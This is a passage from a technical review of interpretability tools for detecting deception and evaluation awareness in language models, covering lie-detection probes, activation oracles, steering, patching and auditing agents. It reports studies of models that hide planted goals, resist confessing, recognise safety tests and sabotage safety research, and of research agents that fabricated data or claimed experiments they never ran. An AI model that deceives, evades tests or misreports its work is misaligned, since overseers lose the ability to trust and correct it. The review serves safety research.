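In the running example, the system prompt that casts the model as a car salesman might have this effect. To distinguish dishonesty from the artificiality of the prompt, the researcher would collect honest and dishonest answers under both artificial and natural prompts, then test whether the probe separates lies from honest answers within each kind of prompt. Testing on natural prompts alone is harder, because real lies are rare and someone has to establish that the model knew the truth.

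The study's probes use activations taken before each layer's residual connection, which adds the layer's output to the residual stream. vLLM-Lens captures the residual stream itself, so its code may need changes to supply the right input for these probes.

False alarms are the main practical limit on long transcripts. Suppose a lie-detection probe catches 90% of dishonest transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 20 out of 10,000 transcripts are dishonest, it finds 18 of them along with about 100 honest ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. A 1% false-alarm rate for each message is much worse. In a conversation with 40 messages, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

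1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy on agentic transcripts should say whether the accuracy is per token, per message or per conversation. The vLLM-Lens test with three lie-detection probes measured only speed, not accuracy.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are more flexible than probes because a researcher can ask a new question without training a new probe. Developers usually make an oracle from a copy of the model they want to study, called the target model. The oracle's prompt contains activations inserted from the target and states which layer they came from.

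The oracle learns from three kinds of example:

- Questions about the target's behavior under a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. A model that can see the system prompt writes the correct answers.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a text is positive.
- Prediction of the text before or after the token that an activation came from. This needs no human labels, so it can supply as much data as the developers want.

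The developers then tested the oracles on tasks unlike the training data. Three of these tasks used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one task, Taboo, the model gives hints about a word but never says it, even when asked directly. The developers gave the oracle the model's activations from the token that marks the assistant's turn and asked, "What is the secret word?"

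The oracle beat every other method on two of the three secret-keeping tests. On the third, Secret Side Constraint, it beat the other white-box methods but lost to black-box prompting, which could get the model to reveal its secret. In a fourth test, the oracle had to identify what had changed in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data. The developers gave it the difference between the original model's activations and the changed model's. The oracle did about as well as specialized interpretability methods, although it had never trained on such differences.

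The oracle was trained on activations collected from the original model, before the fine-tuning that introduced all of these secrets. It had no training data from the model it was tested on, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. Larger and more varied training sets also improved the results, on models from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters and on Claude Haiku 3.5.

A weakness of the comparison is that, for the secret-keeping tests, the developers took the rival methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of running all the methods together. Differences in prompts or scoring could account for part of a small gap. A common harness would help because it could give every method the same model, questions and grading.

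The developers also warn that an oracle may be too capable. The target model might have represented several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and the oracle could make that inference itself. At worst, it may invent a plausible answer. A useful control would be to ask the same question about activations from the original model, which has no secret. If the oracle gives the same answer, it is guessing. Oracles are also slower than probes because they must generate several tokens to answer each question.

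The researchers knew the answer beforehand in every secret-keeping test. Access to model internals clearly worked better than black-box questioning for two of the secrets, but researchers have yet to show the same advantage for secrets that nobody planted.

### Oracles and probes in Petri

Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, runs on Inspect. An auditor model plays the users and tools in an invented situation and tries to provoke bad behavior from the target model. Another model reads the transcript and grades it. An oracle could give the grader evidence about what the target was representing when it acted.

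The vLLM-Lens provider for Inspect supports running an activation-oracle solver in Petri and probes for attempted subversion in ControlArena, a library for testing safeguards against misbehaving agents. The developers list these as example uses and don't give audit results for either.

Anthropic has also used model internals in its audits. According to Smith, the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the report published with the model) describes the steering method that the GLM-5 team replicated.

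During the same model's audit, Anthropic's researchers also used natural language autoencoders. In these, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers train the two models together, rewarding a description only if it contains enough information for the reconstruction. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated when it hadn't said so, which a search of the transcripts would have missed. A description can contain false statements even when the reconstruction succeeds, so a researcher would want to confirm a surprising statement with a probe or a behavioral test.

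### What behavioral tests can find alone

Many results on evaluation awareness did not require access to model internals. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a description of an experiment on GPT-5 in which testers planted fake evaluation labels in some tasks. The model was more likely to refuse when a label suggested a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and its final answers rarely mentioned the label. Because the testers chose which tasks had labels, they could show that the labels changed the model's behavior, and any API customer could run the same experiment.

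Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker describes removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning and letting the model continue, which increased covert behavior. With an open model, this requires only a custom solver in a harness. Commercial APIs often hide the reasoning or don't let customers replace it, and the method can't remove a suspicion that the model hasn't written down.

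In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make the test harder to recognize. They built a more realistic environment on Petri, in which the model acts as a research assistant at an AI company. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell the scenarios from real deployment. This approach works on closed models and avoids the side effects of steering, but each new environment takes effort to build, and a later model may recognize it as a test.

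Newer open models have shown similar behavior in such tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research ran a version of Anthropic's misalignment test on the successors to the models that Read and colleagues studied. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and GLM 5.1 39% on its measure of evaluation awareness. Højmark and Newman read transcripts and found that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions might influence its own future training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). They hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and nobody would have known to train a probe for it.

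Behavioral tests therefore take fewer resources and are the better place to start, and they may be enough for models that write down their suspicions. They are weakest when the transcript contains no sign of suspicion. For its main case studies in one audit, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, but it acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

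### Where internal access changed the finding

| Study | Software | Effect of internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's own systems | Changed it: misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Blackmail test, compared by transcript | None in this comparison |
| GLM-5 steering | Blackmail test, with MATH and BFCL | Uncertain, since an unrelated vector had a similar effect |
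| Hua and colleagues | Their own research code | Changed it: steering recovered the known deployment behavior |
| Activation oracles | Their developers' own code | Changed it for two of three secrets; prompting was better on the third |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own systems | Changed it: revealed suspicions missing from the text |
| Souly and colleagues | Petri, which runs on Inspect | None, since the audit relied on behavior |

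The clearest gains from using model internals came in evaluations run on a company's private systems and on separate research code. Souly and colleagues' audit ran on a common harness but didn't use the model's internals.

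## One full experiment, and the steps a harness cannot yet express

Testing whether a direction in a model's activations controls its lying requires several of these methods. In the full lie-detection experiment, a researcher collects answers, fits a probe, uses it to score conversations, steers the model, patches activations and computes gradients. The numbers below are illustrative and assume Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

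### Collecting paired answers

The researcher asks the model 2,000 factual questions twice, once under the honest system prompt and once under the deceptive prompt, which casts the model as a salesman. Suppose the model answers 1,500 correctly under the honest prompt and gives false answers to 900 of those under the deceptive one. The researcher then has 900 pairs, each with a true and a false answer to the same question.

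The other 600 questions, which the model answered truthfully under both prompts, are also worth keeping. If a probe flags the truthful answers given under the deceptive prompt, it has learned to recognize the prompt instead of the lie.

Both harnesses handle this step well because it uses only text. In Inspect, each question becomes two samples with a shared pair number in their metadata. In the LM Evaluation Harness, the two prompts become two tasks. Neither harness matches the pairs, so a short script has to join them from the finished logs. With nnsight alone, the researcher also has to write the code that loads the questions and grades the answers.

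### Fitting a probe and choosing its layer

Inspect can return the activations along with the answers, through the Hugging Face provider or vLLM-Lens. The LM Evaluation Harness can't, so this experiment doesn't use it for the probe work.

For each layer, the researcher averages the activations over the reply's tokens to get one vector xᵢ per answer, with a label yᵢ of 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize

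L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where pᵢ = sigmoid(w·xᵢ + b) and λ sets a penalty on large weights. With 500 pairs for training, there are 1,000 vectors of 4,096 entries each. When there are fewer vectors than entries, some w can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training answers is therefore useless as evidence.

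The researcher compares the layers on another 200 pairs. If every probe's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error on 400 answers is 1.5 percentage points. With 32 layers and independent errors, the highest-scoring probe would look about 3 points more accurate than it is. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real overestimate is smaller, but the researcher still reports the accuracy on the last 200 pairs, which were not used to choose the layer.

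Neither harness has a step designed for this work. A scorer receives one sample and returns its grade, whereas fitting a probe takes all the samples at once and produces a file of weights. The harness also doesn't record which questions were used for training, layer selection and testing. An Inspect user has to export the activations to a separate script, while an nnsight user can do everything in a single script.

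### Scoring a conversation as it happens

Next, the model negotiates with a simulated buyer for ten turns, and the probe scores each reply before the buyer responds. If the score is above a threshold, the buyer asks to see the car's service record. The researcher can set the threshold so that only 1% of replies in honest negotiations exceed it. A threshold from the single-question data may not work for negotiations.

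A custom Inspect solver can run this loop. After each model call, it reads the activations from the output's metadata, applies the probe and chooses the buyer's next message. vLLM-Lens suits the task better than the Hugging Face provider, which would return activations from every layer for the whole conversation at every turn. nnsight can also produce the probe scores, but the researcher has to write the buyer, the conversation loop and the logging.

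Once the buyer reacts to the probe's scores, the rest of the conversation depends on them. To measure how often the model lies in ordinary negotiations, the researcher needs a second set of runs in which the solver records the scores but doesn't use them.

### Steering, with random directions as controls

The probe's weights are usually a poor choice of steering vector. If the activations for lies and truths form two normally distributed clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has

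w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_lie − μ_honest)

where the μ's are the average activations. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which activations normally vary little, and a large push in such a direction can put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. The plain difference v = μ_honest − μ_lie avoids this.

The researcher tests v and 19 random vectors of the same length at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the unsteered model, that makes 81 conditions, and asking the 200 test questions in each produces 16,200 replies. The LM Evaluation Harness would need 81 separate runs, whereas vLLM-Lens can run every condition on one loaded model. Among Inspect's local providers, only TransformerLens can steer without a custom provider. NDIF documents a `model.edit()` function in nnsight that creates a persistently steered version of the model and leaves the original unchanged.

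If the researcher reports v's effect at its best strength, a fair comparison also uses each random vector at its own best strength. Random vectors are still a fairly weak control, because in 4,096 dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to v and to most other directions the model uses. A stronger control is to shuffle the truth labels, recalculate the difference in averages and rescale it to the length of v.

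The outcome to measure is the share of false answers in the text. The probe's score at the steered layer is partly circular, since

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + αw·v

The last term shifts the raw score by the same amount whatever the model writes.

### Patching between matched runs

Inspect runs samples independently, so a sample for the deceptive prompt can't wait for an activation from the honest one. Putting both prompts in a single sample and writing a solver that makes all the calls avoids this problem.

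*vLLM-lens* documents no option for replacing an activation, but adding a vector at a chosen position is enough. The solver sends both prompts, captures the last token's activation at one layer in each, and computes

δ = h_honest − h_deceptive

It then sends the deceptive prompt again with δ as the steering vector, at a scale of 1 and with `norm_match` off. Assuming the plug-in simply adds the vector, this is a patch, because h_deceptive + δ = h_honest. Prefix caching should be off, because a patch would have no effect at a position that vLLM doesn't recompute.

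To measure the patch, the solver needs the difference between the logits of the true and false answers. Inspect returns log probabilities instead, but a log probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so

log p_true − log p_false = z_true − z_false

where the z's are the logits. Both tokens have to be among the 20 that vLLM can return.

Patching the last token's activation after the final layer is a good test of whether this works. The next-token probabilities depend only on that activation, so the patch should have an effect of 1, apart from rounding. Any other result means the solver is capturing and adding at different points, or the plug-in is rescaling the vector.

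Patching every layer for 200 pairs takes 6,400 patched requests and 400 baselines, each generating one token. The method covers only the residual stream. nnsight can also patch other components, and it runs both prompts in one trace. TransformerLens hooks can patch too, but the researcher has to manage the pairs. The LM Evaluation Harness has no way to do so.

### Tracing the effect with gradients

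The next step is attribution patching. In nnsight, with `h_honest` saved from an earlier trace and `t` and `f` as the token IDs of the true and false answers, the code for one layer is:

```python
with model.trace(deceptive_prompt):
    h = model.model.layers[15].output
    h.requires_grad_(True)
    h_deceptive = h.detach().save()
    z = model.lm_head.output[0, -1]
    m = z[t] - z[f]
    with m.backward():
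        g = h.grad.save()

change = ((h_honest - h_deceptive[0, -1]) * g[0, -1]).sum()
```

Dividing `change` by the difference in m between the honest and deceptive runs puts it on the same scale as a real patch. One backward pass can supply the gradients for every layer and token, whereas a full map of a 100-token prompt would take 3,200 patches. The estimate assumes m changes linearly, which is often wrong for large differences. The researcher should therefore confirm the twenty or so largest estimates with real patches.

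vLLM can't do this because it discards the intermediate values that a backward pass needs. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, the keys and values that vLLM keeps take 131 KB per token. The three large vectors inside each MLP would add about 2.75 MB per token, or 21 times as much, and a long batch would soon fill the GPU.

Inspect's Hugging Face provider has the PyTorch model in memory, but the Transformers function it uses to generate text turns off gradient tracking. A scorer could take the model object from the provider and run its own forward and backward passes, but this would effectively be a separate PyTorch script inside the scorer, and it would bypass the provider's batching and logging.

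### What each tool can do

| Step | Inspect with a local provider | Inspect with vLLM-Lens | LM Evaluation Harness | nnsight alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and grade answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs grading code |
| Capture activations | Yes | Yes, residual stream | No | Yes |
| Fit a probe, choose a layer | Separate script | Separate script | No | Same script |
| Score each turn live | Custom solver | Custom solver | No | Needs conversation code |
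| Steer at several strengths | TransformerLens or a custom provider | Yes, per request | One setting per run | Yes |
| Patch between runs | TransformerLens with custom code | Custom solver, residual stream only | No | Yes |
| Compute gradients | Only by bypassing the provider | No | No | Yes, with Transformers |

### Identifying a probe in the log

A log should let another researcher identify the probe that produced a score. Inspect might record that the scorer used `path=lie.pt` and `layer=16`. If someone retrains the probe and saves it under the same name, the next log will show the same path and layer even though its scores come from a different probe. The same can happen with SAEs and steering vectors.

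Researchers have no common way to share these files. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) uses files from two Hugging Face repositories for experiments on Qwen3-1.7B. One provides a lens, which translates activations into words, and the other provides a vector that makes the model answer in capitals. In miLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible API*, a request names a saved steering profile, such as `honesty-amplification`, but doesn't include the vector or the layer, so a log of the request wouldn't identify the intervention.

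A cheap remedy is to log a cryptographic hash of the file, which changes whenever the file does.

NDIF's *INterpretability Interchange Format (INIF)*, a more ambitious proposal, is a JSON-based file format for passing transcripts between harnesses such as Inspect and tools such as nnsight and nnterp. Each sample contains its tokens, evaluation scores, and named ranges that mark the messages, including the reasoning and tool calls within the model's turns. Tokens can also have extra values, such as the output of a probe. One command converts an Inspect log to INIF. An archive version compresses each sample separately, so a program can read one transcript without loading the rest.

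For the negotiation, the ranges would separate the model's statements from the buyer's, and the probe's score could be stored with each token. But the converter starts from an Inspect log, which normally stores text without token IDs. It presumably tokenizes the text again, which could shift the token positions. The format also has no dedicated field for a probe's identity, so users would have to agree on one.

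INIF is at an early stage. The package page for version 0.0.1, *INterpretability Interchange Format (INIF)*, describes a layout with tags on individual tokens and negative IDs for shared sequences, while the repository's documentation describes named ranges and text identifiers. In April 2026, NDIF's GitHub page showed 891 stars for nnsight and one for INIF.

### Three ways to connect the software

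The harness can call the interpretability tool, as Inspect does with vLLM-Lens. This works well for the live negotiation, because the solver already controls the conversation and the log stores each score with its reply. Training probes this way is awkward, because every step has to run inside a solver, a scorer or a model call.

Alternatively, an interpretability script can call the harness. Inspect's `eval()` is a Python function, so a script can fit the probe, run the evaluation once for each steering strength, and then read the logs. The TransformerLens provider already requires this. However, the script regains control only when an evaluation finishes, so reacting to a score mid-conversation still requires a custom solver.

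Both programs can also send requests to the same model server. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a vLLM server can take several minutes to start for a large model, but a user can start it once and connect Inspect to it. A notebook for patching experiments could use the same server, so the GPUs would need to hold only one copy of the weights.

A newer candidate for the shared server is interp-engine, the open-source software behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, says the software runs on vLLM by default and can read and write at 34 points, which have the same names in every model architecture. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its throughput was more than 40 times that of Transformers. Lin also checked its outputs for over 50 models against those of other engines and found errors in several of those engines. A researcher would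 probably have to write the Inspect provider for it.

If two programs share a server and one changes a server-wide steering setting, the other's answers change too, so interventions should apply to single requests. Running separate steered and unsteered servers can also go wrong. Inspect keeps one server entry per base model name, so if a single run uses the same model at two addresses, it sends all the requests to the first, and the researcher ends up comparing the steered model with itself. Using separate Inspect processes should avoid this.

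Any of these arrangements would be easier to maintain if vLLM had a standard way to return all kinds of activations. DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* mentions dozens of requests for internal data in vLLM's issue tracker, and proposals for returning it without disrupting normal serving.

### The case for keeping them separate

For much of this experiment, the harness and a separate interpretability script need to share only token IDs. The harness can run the evaluation on an unmodified engine and save the exact IDs, and the script can run the model on them again to train probes, patch activations or compute gradients.

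Keeping the activation tool separate from the harness also protects the benchmark. Scores can be used to compare models over time only if the software that produces them stays stable, but activation tools depend on engine code that changes every few months. A faulty hook can change the answers the harness grades without the researcher noticing. When the programs are separate, the researcher can repair or replace the activation tool without repeating the evaluation.

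Large interpretability jobs may not need a benchmark. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified an inference server to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's engineers wanted to study the concepts the model represents, so a task library and scorers would have helped little.

This is a convincing argument for fitting probes, attribution patching and most patching on fixed prompts. It doesn't work for the negotiation, where the probe's score determines the buyer's next question, or for steering an agent whose later actions depend on its steered replies.

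### Closed models

Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model, whatever software they use, because the developer doesn't release the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) released the training code for the autoencoders that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, along with trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore use the method on open models, but they can't repeat the audit without Claude's activations.

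Outsiders therefore have to use open-weight models, which are some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. These were the results for December 3, 2026:

| Model | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | |
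| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grows daily until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures exclude unreleased models, so the lag behind the most advanced systems is probably greater. A researcher may also have to wait for a plug-in to support the new model's architecture.

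The lag measures capability, not honesty. Two models with the same score may lie in different situations because their developers trained them differently, so a probe's success on Kimi isn't evidence that it would work on Claude. The developer of a closed model could let outsiders test a probe without giving them the weights. It would run the probe on its own servers, much as NDIF does for open models, and return only the scores.

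## AI agents as users of interpretability tools

In the lie-detection experiment so far, a human researcher has planned each step and noticed when a result looked wrong. An AI agent could take over much of this work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it writes code or calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. A researcher might ask an agent whether a chat model lies when it plays a salesman, and whether some direction in the chat model's activations controls the lying. The agent would pick the layers, write the hooks, run the chat model (the target) and report a conclusion.

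Interpretability software has to compensate for the limits of the agents that use it. An agent relies on the documentation it reads and on its training data, which may describe an older version of a library such as nnsight, whereas someone who has used the library for a year knows its pitfalls. Unless the loaded model and saved activations persist between steps, the agent has to reload the model and recompute the activations, and every failed attempt uses GPU time. The agent also has to distinguish bugs from real findings, and people often check only its final report.

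### Keeping the model loaded

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, a 2025 account of several months of using agents for interpretability research, mainly recommends giving the agent a live Jupyter notebook. A notebook runs cells of code in a single Python process that stays open, so a model loaded in one cell is still in memory for the next. Most coding agents instead write and run scripts, and each run starts a new process. If a script spends several minutes loading a model and then fails on a trivial error, the agent has to load the model again to test its correction.

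If loading takes L minutes and each attempt takes t minutes, n attempts take

scripts: n(L + t), notebook: L + nt

If a model takes 5 minutes to load and an agent makes 30 attempts of 20 seconds each, the work takes 160 minutes with scripts that reload the model for every attempt and 15 minutes with a notebook that loads it once.

Like a script, an `inspect eval` command with a local provider loads the model, runs the task, writes a log and exits. Connecting Inspect to a running vLLM server avoids reloading the model, but the agent still can't look at a tensor that the task didn't save. However, each harness run starts from a known state. In a notebook, an agent might attach a steering hook in cell 12 and forget to remove it, so that the "unsteered" baseline in cell 20 is steered too. It is therefore worth rerunning the whole notebook in a fresh process before accepting its result.

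Goodfire has open-sourced its notebook system. According to Goodfire's *Scribe* page, one command starts a Jupyter server and launches Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI with tools for using it. The agent receives text, errors and images from each cell. In one trial, Goodfire gave its agent a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found one that is active on ribosomal RNA, a feature human researchers had already reported in the model's preprint. In another trial, the agent steered an image generator with the difference between activations for smiling and frowning faces, the same method used for the honesty vector.

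### False findings

An agent writing software can run a test suite to check its code, but an experiment has no such test. Goodfire found that its agents were too optimistic about their results. They mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for example by accepting an accuracy of 100% at face value. They also described an F1 score of 0.5 (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) as meaningful signal, and some made up data when they couldn't get the real dataset.

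An agent can easily make such mistakes in the lie-detection experiment. If it forgets to hold out some questions for testing the probe, the probe will easily reach 100% accuracy. If it tests 32 layers at four steering strengths and none has a real effect, about six of the 128 results will still pass a 5% significance test, and a report that mentions only those six would look convincing.

Goodfire uses a second model as a critic during or after an experiment. In one example, GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors the critics catch, and it expected many of these problems to fade as models improved. It also treats agreement between several agents as replication. This is weaker evidence than agreement between research groups, because copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

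Some agents have also claimed to have run experiments they didn't run. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes agents that reported ablations (tests that remove part of a model) when their code showed they hadn't done them. The speaker's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether the work followed its plan, whether rerunning it gives the same result and whether the finding extends to new cases. But MechEvalAgent also relies on agents, and the speaker says nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the agents it uses.

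*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents carry out causal tests. The benchmark has 84 small transformers with known circuits, which are sets of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task. The circuits have 163 components in all. For each component, the agent, HyVE, looks at activations, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention such as activation patching. It then puts the component into one of five categories. At the end, it describes the whole task.

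| Model running HyVE | Code runs without errors | Components in the right category | Tasks described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 79% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 62% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 74% | 63% |

Always choosing the most common category would classify 44% of the components correctly. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's tests the soundest, but nearly half of its code runs failed. The failures usually came from simple mistakes, such as wrong tensor shapes, misused TransformerLens functions and positions shifted by the start-of-text token. A tool that handles shapes and positions automatically would prevent many of these failures.

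Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, which ran the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It performed a causal intervention on only 15 of them. On 12 it relied on observation alone, and on four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the target. Yet it described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same share as HyVE. Someone who graded only the final answers wouldn't have noticed that Claude Code had skipped the causal intervention on about half of the tasks.

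Results varied more on a larger natural circuit, which adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. HyVE explained eight of ten components correctly with Claude, but with Gemini it got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for its cause.

Giving an agent more freedom to experiment doesn't always produce better explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain six circuits from published research. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. A simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass did about as well. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a similar result for SAE features. An agent that could test its hypotheses and steer the model matched the scores of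 Delphi, an automated pipeline from EleutherAI.

Haklay and colleagues also question how much can be concluded from a match with published work. Claude showed signs of having memorized at least one of the six analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The published answers weren't always reliable either. Researchers had labeled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 other texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Khan and colleagues' artificial circuits avoid both problems, but they are simpler than most real circuits.

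### Agents that search for planted behavior

Alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behavior in a model, is the best-studied use of interpretability agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent that could chat with a target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The target had a hidden goal that Anthropic had earlier challenged teams of human researchers to find. The agent found it in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

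According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same target, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on a new one. The agents also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, in ways that a human wouldn't. Two other agents studied only behavior. One wrote evaluations that distinguished models with a planted behavior from models without it in 88% of runs, and the other found seven of ten planted behaviors in hundreds of conversations.

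Comparing tools requires more than one target. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviors such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Two of the four learned the behavior from example conversations and two from synthetic documents that describe it. The researchers then trained each pair not to confess, using supervised fine-tuning (imitating replies that give nothing away) for one version and KTO, which also penalizes confessions, for the other.

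The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra kind of tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
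| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text without chat formatting. In user persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's reply. The successful versions used another model to write many varied prompts, ran them and returned every prompt with its response. None of this requires activations, so a harness could offer all three techniques on an open model.

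The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. They helped most on targets that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confessing, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For targets trained on conversations, with the same training against confessing, the rate stayed at about 34%. For KTO-trained targets, it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Each group has only 224 runs without extra tools, which gives a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the falls may be partly due to chance.

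Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. The logit lens and SAEs helped little overall, but could make a large difference in individual cases. For one target that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles, but prefilling with generated prompts succeeded in 15. For a target that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. User persona sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

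These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability tools were key. The choice of target model may partly explain this. Sheshadri and colleagues based their document training on earlier work with the hidden-goal model, and their document-trained targets were the ones where white-box tools helped.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. They found that tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

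Often the agent didn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Sheshadri and colleagues say in their announcement of the benchmark that agents often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Generating prompts automatically helped because it did the repetitive work for the agent.

Tools could also distract the agent. Targets steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on those. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tools. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. They found some behaviors this way but missed others that ordinary chat usually reveals.

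The agent could have correct evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One target model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that only works for the given test cases. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were a strong clue. The agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

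Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a more capable agent might use the tools better. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that capability isn't the whole problem. The study tested whether tools help an agent predict the effect of changing a prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

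The agent read the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. For true claims, the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and for false ones by no more than 15. The agent could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions compared with reading the conversation alone.

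Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn this result. It held for two target models, and with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but the result still held. Karvonen was not a skeptic of these tools, having led the development of activation oracles.

The tools changed the agent's answers, but the improvements and the mistakes canceled out. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output said that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

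This is strong evidence against expecting agents to predict better when given descriptions of activations. It is weaker evidence about steering or patching, which the researchers excluded because an agent that can intervene could come close to measuring the answer directly. The causes they studied were also in the prompt, where the agent could already read them, whereas a hidden loyalty that comes from training may not appear anywhere in a conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, says that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains and calls this an open problem. It cites Karvonen's work for this, so it isn't separate evidence.

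Two studies from October 2026 show how much such results depend on the setup. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an agent audit 163 models with a planted gender or race bias in a clinical setting. Among models with a gender bias, a lens that translates activations into words revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a race bias, the lens revealed more in those with higher accuracy on the clinical task (+0.49). A tool's apparent usefulness therefore depends partly on the target model's training.

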